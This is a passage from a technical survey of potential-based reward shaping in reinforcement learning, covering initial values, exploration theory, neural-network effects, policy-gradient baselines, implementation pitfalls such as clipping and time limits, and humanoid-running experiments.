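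Starting the table's entries at 1 is the optimistic case, which is supposed to be safe, and it does lead the agent to try everything. But even a polynomial number of steps can be far more than a project has. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first try of a best action lowers its entry by only 0.005, and 100,000 steps allow an average of 40 tries for each of the grid's 2,500 state-action pairs.

### A constant that repairs the start

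Designers can't always choose the starting values, so Müller and Kudenko adjust the potential instead. They shift it by a constant in every state except the terminal ones:

Φ_b(s) = Φ(s) − b/(1 − γ)

On an ordinary move, the shift adds −γb/(1 − γ) + b/(1 − γ) = b to the shaping reward. The order of the states stays the same, and every ordinary move earns b more. If the true reward for an ordinary step is r, the right choice is

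b = (1 − γ)q − r.

The condition r + F + b > (1 − γ)q then becomes F > 0, so an action looks good on its first try exactly when its original shaping reward is positive.

Wiewiora's equivalence makes it easier to see what the shift does. An unshaped learner would behave the same way if its table started at

q + Φ(s) − b/(1 − γ) = Φ(s) + r/(1 − γ).

The expression no longer contains the original starting value q. Its last term is the return from receiving r forever, so before the designer's hints are added, the repaired learner in effect starts with the value of never reaching the goal.

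The grid experiments tested starting values of −1, 0 and 1 with a potential based on the distance to the goal. When only the goal gave a reward, the matching values of b were −0.05, 0 and 0.05. In each case, training converged within 250,000 steps only with the matching value, so a mismatch of 0.05 per step was enough to prevent this even with a perfect potential.

A second version of the task gave a reward of −1 for every step, which leads to the same optimal policy. The matching shift was again the only one that produced fast convergence, but only in some of its five runs, and the others did not converge at all. Here b is about 1, so the shift lowers every nonterminal potential by about 20. Terminal potentials have to stay at zero, so ending an episode adds about 20 to the reward. The program ended episodes after 250 steps wherever the agent was, and in some runs the agent kept returning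 to the square where time had run out. Enough random exploration would eventually lead the agent to the real goal, but not before training ended.

Multiplying the potential by a constant can't replace the shift. With q = 0, a goal reward of 1 and a potential of 5 next to the goal, the agent receives 1 − 5 = −4 when it first reaches the goal, which makes that step look worse than any untried action. The potential therefore has to stay between the ordinary step reward and the goal reward, each reduced by (1 − γ)q. If the goal reward is no larger than the ordinary step reward, no potential can meet these conditions.

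### Progress that earns a penalty

Even when the starting values match, a potential can discourage good moves. Let q and r be zero, and suppose that a move raises the potential by δ. The shaping reward is

γ(Φ(s) + δ) − Φ(s) = γδ − (1 − γ)Φ(s),

which is negative whenever

δ < Φ(s)(1 − γ)/γ.

At γ = 0.99 and Φ(s) = 1, any increase in potential smaller than about 0.0101 earns a penalty. Suppose a robot's potential rises from 0 to 1 in 200 equal steps of 0.005. The first 99 steps earn a positive shaping reward, the 100th earns zero, and the last 100 earn a negative reward. Standing still would earn a larger penalty, but the penalty for moving pushes the table entry for the correct action below those of untried actions, so the robot tries these first.

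Müller and Kudenko's inequality implies that, with a positive potential, this problem is worst near the goal, because the required progress grows with Φ(s). They write the opposite, that it is more likely to affect states with a low potential, such as those at the beginning of an episode.

Negative potentials, such as minus the distance to the goal, reward standing still and can even reward a small step backwards. Adding a constant to the potential doesn't solve this, because the unwanted term (1 − γ)Φ(s) differs from state to state.

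The same inequality explains why V∗ encouraged the agent so little. In a task with predictable moves and a reward only at the goal, each correct step raises V∗(s) to V∗(s)/γ, an increase of exactly V∗(s)(1 − γ)/γ, so the best actions earn zero. A potential must rise more steeply than the optimal values to reward progress everywhere.

Müller and Kudenko achieve this by raising a fixed number, 32 in their experiments, to the power of the original potential. Progress of δ in the original potential then earns a positive reward if γ × 32^δ is greater than 1. At γ = 0.95, this requires δ to be above about 0.015, wherever the agent is. On a 25 × 25 grid, one step covers 1/48 of the distance, or about 0.021, so every correct step earns a reward. With a potential that rises in a straight line from 0 to 1, correct steps would start to earn penalties about 40% of the way along. (Dividing the new potential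 by a constant to keep it below the goal reward doesn't change the threshold.)

### How far ahead the learner has to look

The starting values determine how the agent reacts to feedback, but learning speed also depends on how soon useful feedback arrives. In *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning*, Laud and DeJong (2003) define the "reward horizon" as the number of steps a learner has to look ahead from a state to identify the best first action. Their definition also requires the best plan to stand out clearly enough from random variation in rewards. The horizon is as long as the task if all the information comes at the end, and it is 1 if each reward already separates good actions from bad ones.

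They designed an algorithm that uses this horizon directly. In each new state, it tries every plan of that length until it can identify the best one, then fixes that plan's first action. It repeats this in the states that the fixed actions lead to, and stops after enough consecutive episodes pass only through solved states.

Laud and DeJong prove that the number of episodes needed grows exponentially with the reward horizon, but only slightly faster than linearly with the size of the "critical region", roughly the states that an optimal policy visits. The total number of states does not matter. With four actions and predictable outcomes, for example, there are 4 plans of one step, 1,024 plans of five steps and over a billion plans of fifteen steps. A shaping reward that shortens the horizon could therefore greatly reduce the number of episodes needed.

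However, this proof applies to the paper's own algorithm, not to ordinary Q-learning. When the potential is V∗ and moves are predictable, the horizon is 1, yet ordinary Q-learning still failed on the 25 × 25 grid if its values started at −1 or 1. A short horizon makes good decisions easy to recognise, but a learner can still be slow to act on them.

Laud and DeJong also tested ordinary Q-learning, on a simulated two-legged walker that took about 30 actions per episode. They used a shaping function that had worked well in their earlier research and delivered it at different intervals. At the end of each interval, the agent received the average of the shaping rewards for the actions in it. Over ten runs per setting, the walker first averaged at least 11 metres after the following number of episodes:

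| Shaping reward | Episodes |
|---|---|
| After every action | 1,400 |
| After every 5 actions | 2,700 |
| After every 15 actions | 4,500 |
| None | 7,000 |

The agent clearly learned faster when it received feedback more often. But since it received the average for each interval instead of the sum, longer intervals also reduced the total shaping reward. With feedback after every five actions, it received about a fifth as much shaping reward for the same behaviour. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of delay from the effect of a smaller reward.

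*Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) later developed a related measure of difficulty, the "effective horizon". The paper reports that this measure accurately predicted how much shaping changed the amount of experience two widely used deep learning algorithms needed.

### Ruling out parts of the state space

A good guess can also save a learner from exploring places that don't matter. Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022), in *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, study this with UCBVI, an algorithm that explores systematically instead of at random. It estimates the transition probabilities from past experience and adds a bonus to actions it has rarely tried. The bonus has to be large enough to allow for an unfamiliar action leading to the best conceivable return, which is 100 in a task of 100 steps with rewards of up to 1 each.

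Their version also receives a guess Ṽ(s) of each state's optimal value, and a factor β large enough that V∗(s) ≤ βṼ(s) in every state. It uses the guess in two ways:

- It scales the exploration bonus by the guess, so the bonus becomes negligible sooner where little reward is available.
- It caps its estimate of each state's value at βṼ(s), which can rule out whole regions that could not be worth visiting.

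For example, if an agent starts in the middle of a maze, a good guess lets it ignore the half without the goal, while an uninformed learner would have to explore both halves.

Gupta and colleagues measure learning speed by regret, the total return lost over T episodes compared with an optimal policy. Their bound on regret has two parts. The first depends on the task and the quality of the guess, and grows only with the logarithm of T. The second is the usual bound for UCBVI, which grows with the square root of T, but includes only the states that the guess could not rule out. If few states remain, the bound can be much lower than the usual one.

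This result doesn't apply directly to potential-based shaping, because the method never adds the guess to the reward. A starting value gradually disappears from the table as the agent learns, while the cap applies throughout training. The cap also makes the method depend on β. If the guess is zero in a valuable state, no β can satisfy the condition. For less extreme errors, the algorithm can find a suitable β during training.

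### Why potentials leave random exploration as hard as before

Dann, Mansour and colleagues (2022), in *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, seem at first to show that potentials shouldn't help. They study ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent takes a random action with probability ε and otherwise takes the action it considers best. They measure how easily such an agent can discover that its current policy π is not optimal.

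With a table, the measure works as follows. Choose a better policy π′, and let c be the smallest number, at least 1, such that neither π nor π′ visits any pair of state and action more than c times as often as the exploring agent does at the same step. The improvement from π to π′ then counts as

(Vπ′ − Vπ)/√c,

where both values are returns from the start. The largest such number over all choices of π′ is the "myopic exploration gap", α. The agent finds an improvement easily if some better policy is close to what it already does. Up to other factors, the number of episodes it may spend on poor policies grows with 1/α².

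In one of their examples, an agent has to take 13 correct steps through a grid to reach a goal. With ε = 0.1, four actions and a reward only at the goal, 1/α² can be about 3 × 10²¹. If the agent also gets a small bonus every three steps along the correct route, each only on the first visit, 1/α² is at most about 4 × 10⁷. But if the bonuses lead into the wrong corner, the agent follows them there, and its search for the goal is again exponentially long.

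A potential doesn't change how often a policy visits each state, and if the start state has a potential of zero, it doesn't change any policy's return. The gap is therefore the same with and without shaping. Dann and colleagues acknowledge that this seems surprising, since potential-based shaping often works well in practice.

They explain it with a binary tree in which the agent chooses left or right at each level and has to reach one particular leaf. The only true reward is 1 at that leaf. The potential is 1 on every state of the correct path after the root and 0 elsewhere. Without discounting, the shaping reward is 1 for the first correct choice, -1 for leaving the path later, and 0 for all other moves.

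If the table starts at zero, the agent soon finds the first correct choice by random exploration. Whenever it leaves the path after that, it learns from the penalty to try the other choice next time. It finds the whole path in a number of episodes proportional to the tree's depth divided by ε. Without shaping, an agent starting from the same table learns nothing until it reaches the leaf by chance, which takes exponentially long.

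If every entry in the table starts at −1, shaping no longer helps. The penalty for leaving the path brings the entry for the wrong choice to −1, the same value as the entry for the untried correct choice. The agent can't tell them apart and has to guess at each level. In a tree with 20 levels, this takes at least about 2¹⁸, or 262,000, episodes.

Dann and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from optimistic starting values, which their measure deliberately leaves out. This agrees with Wiewiora's equivalence, by which a shaped learner whose table starts at zero behaves like an unshaped one that starts with a value of 1 along the correct path. The learner therefore keeps trying actions there until it finds one that achieves that value. A direct bonus can also help by immediately rewarding a small improvement on the current policy.

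## What a neural network changes

Wiewiora's equivalence between potentials and starting values relies on storing values in a table, whereas a neural network shares its parameters across states. The proof of policy invariance still holds with a network, because it concerns the returns that policies earn, which are the same however a program stores its estimates. However, the storage method does affect which policy a learner ends up with.

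### The ranking of policies survives

A network can represent only some policies. A small one might be unable to steer differently in two similar-looking corridors, for example, so the optimal policy may be out of its reach. Potential-based shaping still keeps the policies within its reach in the right order. The shaping rewards on any run from s₀ add up to −Φ(s₀), so if J(π) is a policy's expected true return from the start of the task, its expected shaped return is

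J̃(π) = J(π) − E[Φ(s₀)].

The last term is the average potential of the start states, which is the same for every policy, so the best policy the network can represent stays the best.

With a restricted set of policies, there may be no single policy that is best from every state. One policy may do well in the first corridor and badly in the second, while another does the opposite. Which one has the higher return depends on how often episodes start near each corridor, and shaping doesn't change which one that is. The potential can even use information that the agent can't see, such as the exact position of an object in a simulator, because the cancellation doesn't depend on what the agent observes.

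### A shared estimate that favours the worse action

Ranking policies correctly doesn't guarantee that a learner will find the best one, even with unlimited data. The following constructed example shows how a learner can fail to find it.

There are two states, and every episode ends after one action. In both states, action 1 gives a reward of 1 and action 2 gives a reward of 0. The learner can't distinguish the states, so it has only one estimate per action, the average of that action's rewards in its data. In those data, 90% of the samples of action 1 come from state 1, and 90% of the samples of action 2 come from state 2. The designer sets Φ = 2 in state 1 and Φ = 0 in state 2. Because the episode ends at once, the shaping reward is −Φ(s).

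| | Reward in state 1 | Reward in state 2 | Fitted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1, true reward | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Action 2, true reward | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Action 1, shaped reward | −1 | 1 | 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 1 = −0.8 |
| Action 2, shaped reward | −2 | 0 | 0.1 × (−2) + 0.9 × 0 = −0.2 |

Shaping makes the learner switch from action 1 to action 2, although action 1 is still better by 1 in each state under the shaped reward. Shaping lowers each action's estimated value by the average potential of the states in that action's data, which is 1.8 for action 1 and 0.2 for action 2. The estimate for action 1 therefore falls by 1.6 more, which exceeds the true gap of 1. A table with separate entries for the two states would still favor action 1.

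More data in the same proportions would not help, so a learner trained on a fixed set of recordings would never recover, but one that collects its own experience might. In this example the learner treats both states alike, so if the states come up equally often, its new samples of each action will be split evenly between them. The estimates from those samples alone are 0 for action 1 and −1 for action 2, which is the right order. A real network partly separates states, so its own behaviour can keep the data uneven.

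The same potential can also correct a mistake. Suppose that the reward in state 1 is 2 higher than before for both actions, and that the data are uneven in the opposite direction, with 90% of action 1's samples from state 2 and 90% of action 2's from state 1. Under the true reward, the estimates are 1.2 for action 1 and 1.8 for action 2, so the learner picks the worse action. Subtracting the potential of 2 in state 1 returns the rewards to 1 for action 1 and 0 for action 2 in both states, so the learner picks action 1, the better action.

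### The network learns what the potential leaves over

Both versions of the example follow from an identity that holds for any network. Let f(s, a) be a network that learns Q-values from shaped rewards. Q-learning corrects it in proportion to the temporal-difference error, the gap between the new estimate and the old one:

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ maxₐ′ f(s′, a′) − f(s, a)

Regrouping the terms as in Wiewiora's proof gives r + γ maxₐ′ g(s′, a′) − g(s, a), where g(s, a) = Φ(s) + f(s, a). This is the error of g when it trains on the true reward. The potential has no adjustable parameters, so the same error also changes the parameters of f in the same way. The two learners rank the actions in each state identically, and if they start with the same parameters and see the same experience, they stay identical throughout training. (As before, the potential has to be zero at terminal states.)

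So a network trained with shaping has to learn only the remainder, Q∗ − Φ, and the program in effect adds the potential back. Shaping helps if the remainder is easier to fit than Q∗ and hurts if it is harder. In the first version of the example, one estimate per action could represent the true rewards exactly but not the remainder; in the other version, the reverse was true.

A designer can sometimes tell in advance which case applies. Suppose a robot's true value rises smoothly as its hand approaches a door handle, then jumps by 0.5 when it takes hold. If the potential jumps by 5 at that moment, the network has to learn a drop of 4.5 there. A potential that rises roughly as the true value does would leave a flatter remainder. A large potential can also obscure small differences between actions. If the potential is around 100 and the network fits the remainder to within 1%, its errors are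 around 1, which would hide a difference of 0.1 between two actions.

### When a potential is still a starting value

When values are stored in a table, the potential only sets their starting point, and experience can overwrite it. Bahrpeyma warns against asserting the equivalence between shaping and initialization without qualification when the function approximator is nonlinear, as a neural network is. Wiewiora had suggested that potentials might help an agent with a restricted representation of the state, but left the analysis to future research.

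The identity above implies that the equivalence carries over if f and Φ are weighted sums of the same fixed features. Adding Φ then only changes the starting weights, so the two learners make the same updates, as with a table. A constant potential also works for a deep network whose last layer has an adjustable constant for each action, because adding the potential only changes the starting values of those constants. For other potentials, a deep network that starts out with Φ as its output isn't equivalent to one that has Φ added to its output. Even if their outputs match at first, their parameters differ, so the same error changes their outputs differently.

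*Action Shaping* (2026) studied a similar question with an offset added to a policy's actions instead of its rewards. The offset was linear, and the main part of the policy was a small nonlinear network of a form that can't absorb a linear offset exactly. The median residual at the end of training was 0.786. It fell to 0.012 when the network had an extra linear path that made exact absorption possible. This path started at zero, so it didn't change the network's initial outputs. Rewards work differently from action offsets, but the experiment shows that two networks with identical initial outputs can differ greatly in what they absorb.

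*Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2022) studies adding a constant b to every reward. In an endless task, this raises every optimal Q-value by b/(1 − γ), so a network that starts near zero behaves as if it had started near −b/(1 − γ) on the original task. If b is negative, this starting value is high, and untried actions look better than they are. In a maze with a reward only at the goal, a negative b made Q-learning much faster and beat a method that rewards rarely visited states. A positive b made the learner cautious about actions missing from its data, which helped when it had to learn from a fixed dataset.

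Müller and Kudenko point out that this analysis leaves out terminal states, so in a task that can end, the shift can change which policy is optimal. The comparison with tables is also limited, because an optimistic table entry stays optimistic until the agent tries that action, while the first few updates to a network can lower its estimates for states the agent has never visited. Sun and colleagues nevertheless report gains with deep networks, so the optimism presumably lasts long enough to help in some tasks.

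### Theory for limited networks

Theorems about learning with function approximators usually assume that the approximator can represent the right answer. Dann and colleagues assume that the learner's set of functions contains Q∗, and that a Q-learning update never leads outside the set. Shaping replaces Q∗ with Q∗ − Φ, so it may make a set stop satisfying these assumptions or start satisfying them. Their result that shaping doesn't change the difficulty of ε-greedy exploration is also for tables, which can represent every function.

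Tang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *SUAF*, make the effect of limited capacity more exact. They fix a policy and ask how well a limited number of features, k, can represent its advantages for many different rewards. They calculate the effect of an action on the immediate reward exactly and use the features only for its delayed effects. The error from keeping the best k features is

γ/(1 − γ) × √(σ²ₖ₊₁β²ₖ₊₁ + σ²ₖ₊₂β²ₖ₊₂ + …),

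where σᵢ measures how strongly the current action influences feature i later on, and βᵢ measures how much of the reward lies along that feature. The sum covers only the features that the learner drops.

Shaping changes the βᵢ but not the exact advantages. For example, if the learner drops a single feature whose β under the true reward is 3, a shaping reward that contributes −2 brings the total to 1 and cuts the error to a third, while one that contributes +2 brings the total to 5 and increases the error by two thirds. When Φ is the exact value function of the policy, the expected shaped reward of each action equals its advantage. The delayed part is then zero, so the error is zero no matter how few features the learner keeps.

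That formula gives the smallest average error that k features could achieve over many rewards, and a deep network trained by gradient descent may do worse. The formula also assumes a fixed policy, whereas an agent's policy changes as it learns. Still, it confirms that a potential can have a permanent effect when capacity is limited.

*Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* uses the learner's own estimate of the best available value, multiplied by a constant η, as the potential, so no one has to design one. In theory, the learned state values then settle at 1/(1 + η) of the true ones. With η = 2, a state worth 90 would have a learned value of 30, but the difference between two actions in it would stay the same. That difference would be larger relative to the values the network has to learn, so the network could estimate it more accurately.

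The paper proves convergence for tabular learning when η is below (1 − γ)/(1 + γ), which is about 0.005 at γ = 0.99. In tests on 40 Atari games, with five runs per setting, the best overall value was about 2. This is above the proof's limit for any discount factor, since that limit never exceeds 1. Larger values may still converge because the condition is sufficient but not necessary, but only experiments support the Atari result. The game-by-game comparison also used the best of six shaping strengths for each game, which makes shaping look better than it would with one fixed setting.

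### A potential as a baseline

Policy gradient methods don't choose actions by comparing Q-values, so a potential affects them differently. In their basic form, they adjust the parameters θ by averaging

∇log π(aₜ | sₜ) × Gₜ

over the steps of many episodes. Here Gₜ is the return from step t onwards, and ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the direction that makes the chosen action more probable. With shaping, the potentials cancel from step t to the end of the episode, so the shaped return is Gₜ − Φ(sₜ).

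Researchers already subtract quantities of this kind, called baselines, to reduce noise. A baseline that depends only on the state doesn't change the average update. Murphy gives the reason: the probabilities of all actions in a state always add up to 1, so changing θ can't change their sum. The average contribution of Φ(s) is therefore

Φ(s) × Σₐ π(a | s) ∇log π(a | s) = Φ(s) × ∇ Σₐ π(a | s) = Φ(s) × ∇1 = 0.

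The expected gradient is the same with and without the potential, and only the variance of the gradient estimate can change. The equation for J̃(π) leads to the same conclusion, because shaping shifts the expected return by the same constant at every setting of the parameters. A plot of expected return over the parameters therefore keeps the same peaks, including local optima, and the same flat regions.

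This is a serious limitation when rewards are sparse. If the robot never opens the door in a batch of episodes, all its true returns are zero, and its shaped return from each state is −Φ(s), whatever action it took there. The potential therefore adds noise to the update but no information about which actions were good. A direct bonus for approaching the handle would change the objective and give the update a direction, although it might be the wrong one.

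### When the variance rises

*Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (Gupta, Chandak and colleagues, 2023) proves that potentials can increase variance, although they are often described as reducing it. In a one-step task where every action earns 1, the learner without shaping multiplies each update direction by 1. Setting Φ = 1 changes the multiplier to 0, which removes the noise completely, but Φ = 3 changes it to −2, which quadruples the variance. In this task, any potential above 2 or below 0 produces more variance than no shaping.

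Even the exact value of the current policy isn't always a good baseline. *ABC* (2026), a paper on reducing the variance of policy gradients, gives an example with two actions that earn 0 and 1. If the policy picks the better action with probability p, the variance of the gradient estimate is p(1 − p)³ without a baseline and p(1 − p)(1 − 2p)² with the exact value, p, as the baseline. The baseline reduces the variance from 0.0625 to zero at p = 0.5 but increases it from 0.0009 to 0.0576 at p = 0.9. It increases the variance whenever p is between 2/3 and 1.

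The baseline with the lowest variance also depends on how strongly each action would change the parameters, which is expensive to compute. In practice most methods use the value of the state, and *Shrinking the Variance* (2025) shows that, under the usual simplification, reducing variance then amounts to predicting this value as accurately as possible. A learned critic does exactly that. With shaping, an accurate critic predicts V(s) − Φ(s), and subtracting this from the shaped return gives

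Gₜ − Φ(sₜ) − [V(sₜ) − Φ(sₜ)] = Gₜ − V(sₜ).

The potential Φ no longer appears, so it can improve little when the critic is good. It can help early in training, when the critic's output f is close to zero and Φ + f may be a much better baseline than f alone. It can also help later if the critic fits the values minus Φ better than the full values.

Because of these limits, Gupta, Chandak and colleagues abandon the potential form. Their method learns how to combine the true reward with the designer's bonus, and evaluates each combination by how well the resulting policy performs under the true reward. It can reduce the weight of a harmful bonus to zero, but it adds a second optimisation problem.

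### Generalised advantage estimation

In practice, potentials do steer policy gradient methods, because many of these methods don't use complete returns. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, introduced a widely used alternative. It judges each action by

Âₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …, where δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

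and V is the critic's estimate. The setting λ, between 0 and 1, controls how much weight the later terms receive. At λ = 1, the critic's later estimates cancel and leave the complete return minus V(sₜ). This has no bias but a lot of variance. At λ = 0, only the first term remains, which has much less variance but relies heavily on the critic.

Schulman and colleagues point out that δₜ is the true reward plus a shaping reward with Φ = V. Their method therefore does potential-based shaping with the critic as the potential, but discounts the shaped rewards by γλ instead of γ. If the critic is exact, this steeper discount does no harm, because later shaped rewards average to zero and the first one captures the action's whole expected effect. The steeper discount biases the gradient when the critic is inaccurate.

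A designer's potential adds to this. If the critic f learns from shaped rewards, then δₜ becomes

rₜ + γ[Φ(sₜ₊₁) + f(sₜ₊₁)] − [Φ(sₜ) + f(sₜ)],

so the method behaves as if it had the true rewards and Φ + f as its critic. At the start of training, f is often close to zero. Setting it to exactly zero and collecting the terms for each state gives a total contribution from the potential of

−Φ(sₜ) + γ(1 − λ) [Φ(sₜ₊₁) + γλΦ(sₜ₊₂) + (γλ)²Φ(sₜ₊₃) + …].

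The term −Φ(sₜ) is the baseline again. The rest is a bonus for being in states with a high potential, which doesn't cancel because the method discounts by γλ while the shaping reward uses γ. This bonus has the same form as the heuristic bonus in Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan's method, which also lowers the discount factor to γλ.

For example, suppose the robot's hand moves in one step from a state with potential 0 to one with potential 1, and then stays there. If the task never ends and the update uses complete returns, the shaping rewards add up to zero. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, they contribute 0.0495/0.0595, or about 0.83, so the update makes the move more likely even if the robot has never opened the door.

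This pull fades as f learns to predict V − Φ, if the network can represent it, whereas Cheng and colleagues' bonus lasts until the designer raises λ. So with generalised advantage estimation, a potential can act early in training like a direct bonus that the critic gradually removes. The policy invariance proof does not limit how long this removal takes. If the policy settles on a behaviour before the critic has learned V − Φ, it may keep that behaviour.

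### Clipping and normalising rewards

The cancellation needs the agent to pay back exactly what it received for a potential, and common engineering steps can prevent this.

Many programs clip every reward to between −1 and 1 so that no single reward dominates the updates. In the loop between states A and B, with γ = 0.9 and an exit worth 4, if the designer sets Φ(B) = 5, the shaped rewards are 4.5 for moving to B, −5 for moving back and −1 for the exit. Clipping changes the first two to 1 and −1. Going from A to B and exiting is then worth 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. A round trip earns the same amount but can be repeated, so clipping makes looping forever the best policy, worth about 0.53.

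The remedy is to clip the true reward first and add the shaping reward afterwards. Clipping the true reward may change the task, but adding the shaping reward then doesn't change which policy is optimal for the clipped reward. Clipping the temporal-difference error preserves the identity between f and Φ + f, because both have the same error before clipping.

Normalisation usually divides rewards by a measure of their recent spread. A fixed divisor changes only the scale of the rewards, so the ranking of policies stays the same. If the divisor changes during an episode, the γΦ(s) gained on entering a state and the Φ(s) lost on leaving it are divided by different numbers, so they no longer cancel exactly after discounting. The error is small once the divisor has settled. Subtracting an average reward is riskier because it shifts every step's reward by the same constant, which can change the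 best policy in a task that can end.

Other programs normalise returns instead, by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) shows that this cancels the effect of multiplying all rewards by a positive number and adding a constant, provided that the constant adds the same total to every return. It doesn't cancel shaping with a potential, which lowers the return by a different amount in each state. Shaping can also make the true reward's contribution to the update much smaller. If true returns have a standard deviation of 1 and the potentials of the visited states vary independently of them with a standard deviation of 10, the divisor rises to about 10, and the true reward contributes about a tenth as much as it would without shaping.

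Replay buffers, which store past experience for reuse, cause a similar problem if the potential changes during training. Bahrpeyma warns against updating only one of the two potentials in a stored transition. If old shaping rewards stay in the buffer, the network also learns from several potentials at once, so adding back a single Φ can't recover the true values. Storing the true reward and recalculating both potentials at each update keeps every batch consistent, although the network still has to adjust its remainder whenever Φ changes.

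### Weight decay

Weight decay pulls a network's parameters towards zero during training, to discourage overfitting. With shaping, it pulls the combined estimate Φ + f towards Φ. A network trained without shaping but started at Φ would instead be pulled away from Φ, towards zero. Shaping is therefore no longer equivalent to starting the network at Φ, even for a constant potential if the decay also applies to the last layer's biases.

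Suppose a single adjustable number estimates a reward of 4, and weight decay makes it settle at 80% of its target. Without shaping, it settles at 3.2. With Φ = 3, the target is 1, so the number settles at 0.8, and adding Φ back gives an estimate of 3.8. With Φ = −6, the target is 10, and the estimate is 8 − 6 = 2. The potential's influence persists here, whereas in a table it would fade with experience. Shaping therefore makes the final estimate more accurate if the potential is close to the true value and less accurate if it is far off.

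### Time limits in code

Programs often mishandle time limits even without shaping. When a program cuts off an episode before the task is over, *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) recommends adding an estimate of future value. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) found that this significantly improved training on simulated walking tasks, especially those where agents often reached the time limit. *Gymnasium* (2024), a standard interface between learners and their environments, has separate signals for finished tasks and cut-off episodes, so that learners can add the estimate only when an episode is cut off.

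At a time limit, the program has to keep or drop the potential Φ and the network's estimate f together, because they form a combined estimate, Φ + f. Keeping only one adds a false reward or penalty to the last step.

This mistake can happen when a program reads the next state from the wrong place. Programs often store episodes one after another, so the entry after a cut-off is the start of the next episode. *rl-triton* (2026), a library of routines for calculating returns and advantages on graphics cards, therefore requires a separate input for the value of the state where a truncated episode stopped. The potential in the last shaping reward must also come from that state. If the robot's hand is resting near the handle at Φ = 0.9 when time runs out, its last shaping reward should be 0.99 × 0.9 − 0.9 = −0.009. If the program uses the next episode's start, where Φ = 0, the reward is −0.9, a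 large penalty for being near the handle.

*Learning to Locomote* notes that researchers often overlook the handling of time limits or leave it undocumented. Two programs with the same potential and learning algorithm can therefore give different results because they handle time limits differently, and their published descriptions may not mention this difference.

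## Experiments that compare potential-based with direct shaping

A fair comparison of potential-based and direct shaping gives the same learner the same advice in both forms and judges the results by the true reward. Both forms should also run in the same code, because small details of a program can change the outcome. Few experiments meet all these conditions. Many compare potential-based shaping only with no shaping, and others compare it with a direct reward that contains different advice.

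### A humanoid that learns to run

Jeon and colleagues come closest to this design. They trained a simulated MIT Humanoid to run at commanded speeds. Its arms were fixed, and a neural network controlled its ten leg joints. They used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy gradient method that limits how much each update can change the policy. Each training run used 4,096 simulated robots for 1,000 iterations of 24 steps, or about 98 million steps, and took around half an hour.

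The experiment had three conditions, with ten training runs in each. The first used only the baseline reward for speed and smooth, efficient movement. The second added direct rewards for an upright torso, a body height near 0.60 m, and straight, symmetrical legs. The third used the same three terms as potentials. The researchers tuned the baseline until the robot ran reasonably well, then fixed it and tuned the weights for each kind of shaping, so neither was handicapped by untuned weights. But because the robot could already learn to run with the baseline alone, shaping had little room to speed up training.

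All three conditions reached similar baseline rewards. Training with potentials ended with a slightly higher reward and reached it slightly sooner, an advantage that Jeon and colleagues describe as marginal. Training with direct terms ended slightly below the baseline condition.

The runs with potentials also varied less. The final variance between runs was 0.946 with potentials, 1.905 with direct terms and 2.025 with neither. Jeon and colleagues call the variance with potentials significantly lower, but ten runs are few for comparing variances. If the results are normally distributed, one variance would have to be about four times the other to be significantly different in a standard test at the 5% level, and here the ratio is about two.

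Without shaping, the robot tended to run with its legs turned inward. This gait probably helped it stay upright early in training but often failed in fast turns later. Both kinds of shaping corrected the gait. A potential barely changes which gait is best, so potential-based shaping presumably worked by helping training avoid a poor local optimum.

The mean body height was 0.596 m with direct shaping and 0.639 m with potential-based shaping. Direct shaping therefore kept the robot closer to the 0.60 m target, which is an advantage only if the engineer wanted the trained robot to have that height.

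Jeon and colleagues also found that the robots quickly maximised the direct terms, while the potential-based terms stayed centred on zero throughout training. They take this as support for policy invariance, but the potential-based terms would stay near zero under almost any policy, because the average change of a bounded quantity over many steps is always close to zero.

### What it costs to set γ = 1

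Jeon and colleagues used γ = 1 in the shaping reward and γ = 0.99 in the learner for stability, knowing that this gave up exact invariance. They do not calculate the effect of this mismatch, but the following calculation from their reward table bounds it.

Leaving γ out of the shaping reward, as this program does, adds a direct reward of (1 − γ)Φ(s′), where γ is the learner's discount factor of 0.99. Only this direct reward can change which policy is best.

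1. If Φ always lies between m and M, the direct part varies by at most w = (1 − γ)(M − m) per step.
2. The general bound for direct rewards limits the loss in true return to w/(1 − γ).
3. The factor 1 − γ cancels, so the loss is at most M − m, the range of Φ.

In the reward table, the orientation and height terms each range from 0 to 1 and the joint term from 0 to 4, all with a weight of 1 when used as potentials, so the range of Φ is about 6. If we ignore how the program handles the ends of episodes, the robot can lose at most about 6 because of the mismatch, or 0.4% of the 1,500 it can earn for matching speeds. The corresponding bound for the direct terms was 1,100.

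With γ = 1, any constant added to the potential also cancels out on ordinary steps. A robot that holds a good posture then gets a shaping reward of zero instead of a small penalty, which may partly explain why training became more stable.

### Weights from a tenth to ten times nominal

In a further test, Jeon and colleagues added one shaping term at a time and varied its weight from 0.1 to 10 times the tuned value. Performance under the baseline reward fell far less with potential-based terms than with direct ones. With heavy direct terms, the robot sacrificed the baseline reward to satisfy the added one. The upright-torso term reduced performance the most, because a running body sways and leans into turns.

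The bounds may explain this result. At ten times its tuned value, the orientation potential has a weight of 10, so the γ = 1 mismatch can reduce the return by at most 10, compared with the 1,500 the robot can earn for matching speeds. The direct orientation term has a weight of 50 on every step, so it can add up to 5,000 over a long run, more than three times the maximum for matching speeds.

Part of the difference may come from the size of the shaping terms. The robot makes 100 decisions per second, and its posture changes little in a hundredth of a second, so a potential-based term changes the reward far less per step than a direct term with the same weight. Jeon and colleagues note that the control interval scales the potential-based terms. They did not test weights well above 10, where a potential might also disrupt training. Still, a hundredfold range of workable weights is convenient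 for an engineer choosing them by trial and error, and Jeon and colleagues recommend the potential form mainly for this reason.

### The same potential with a different constant

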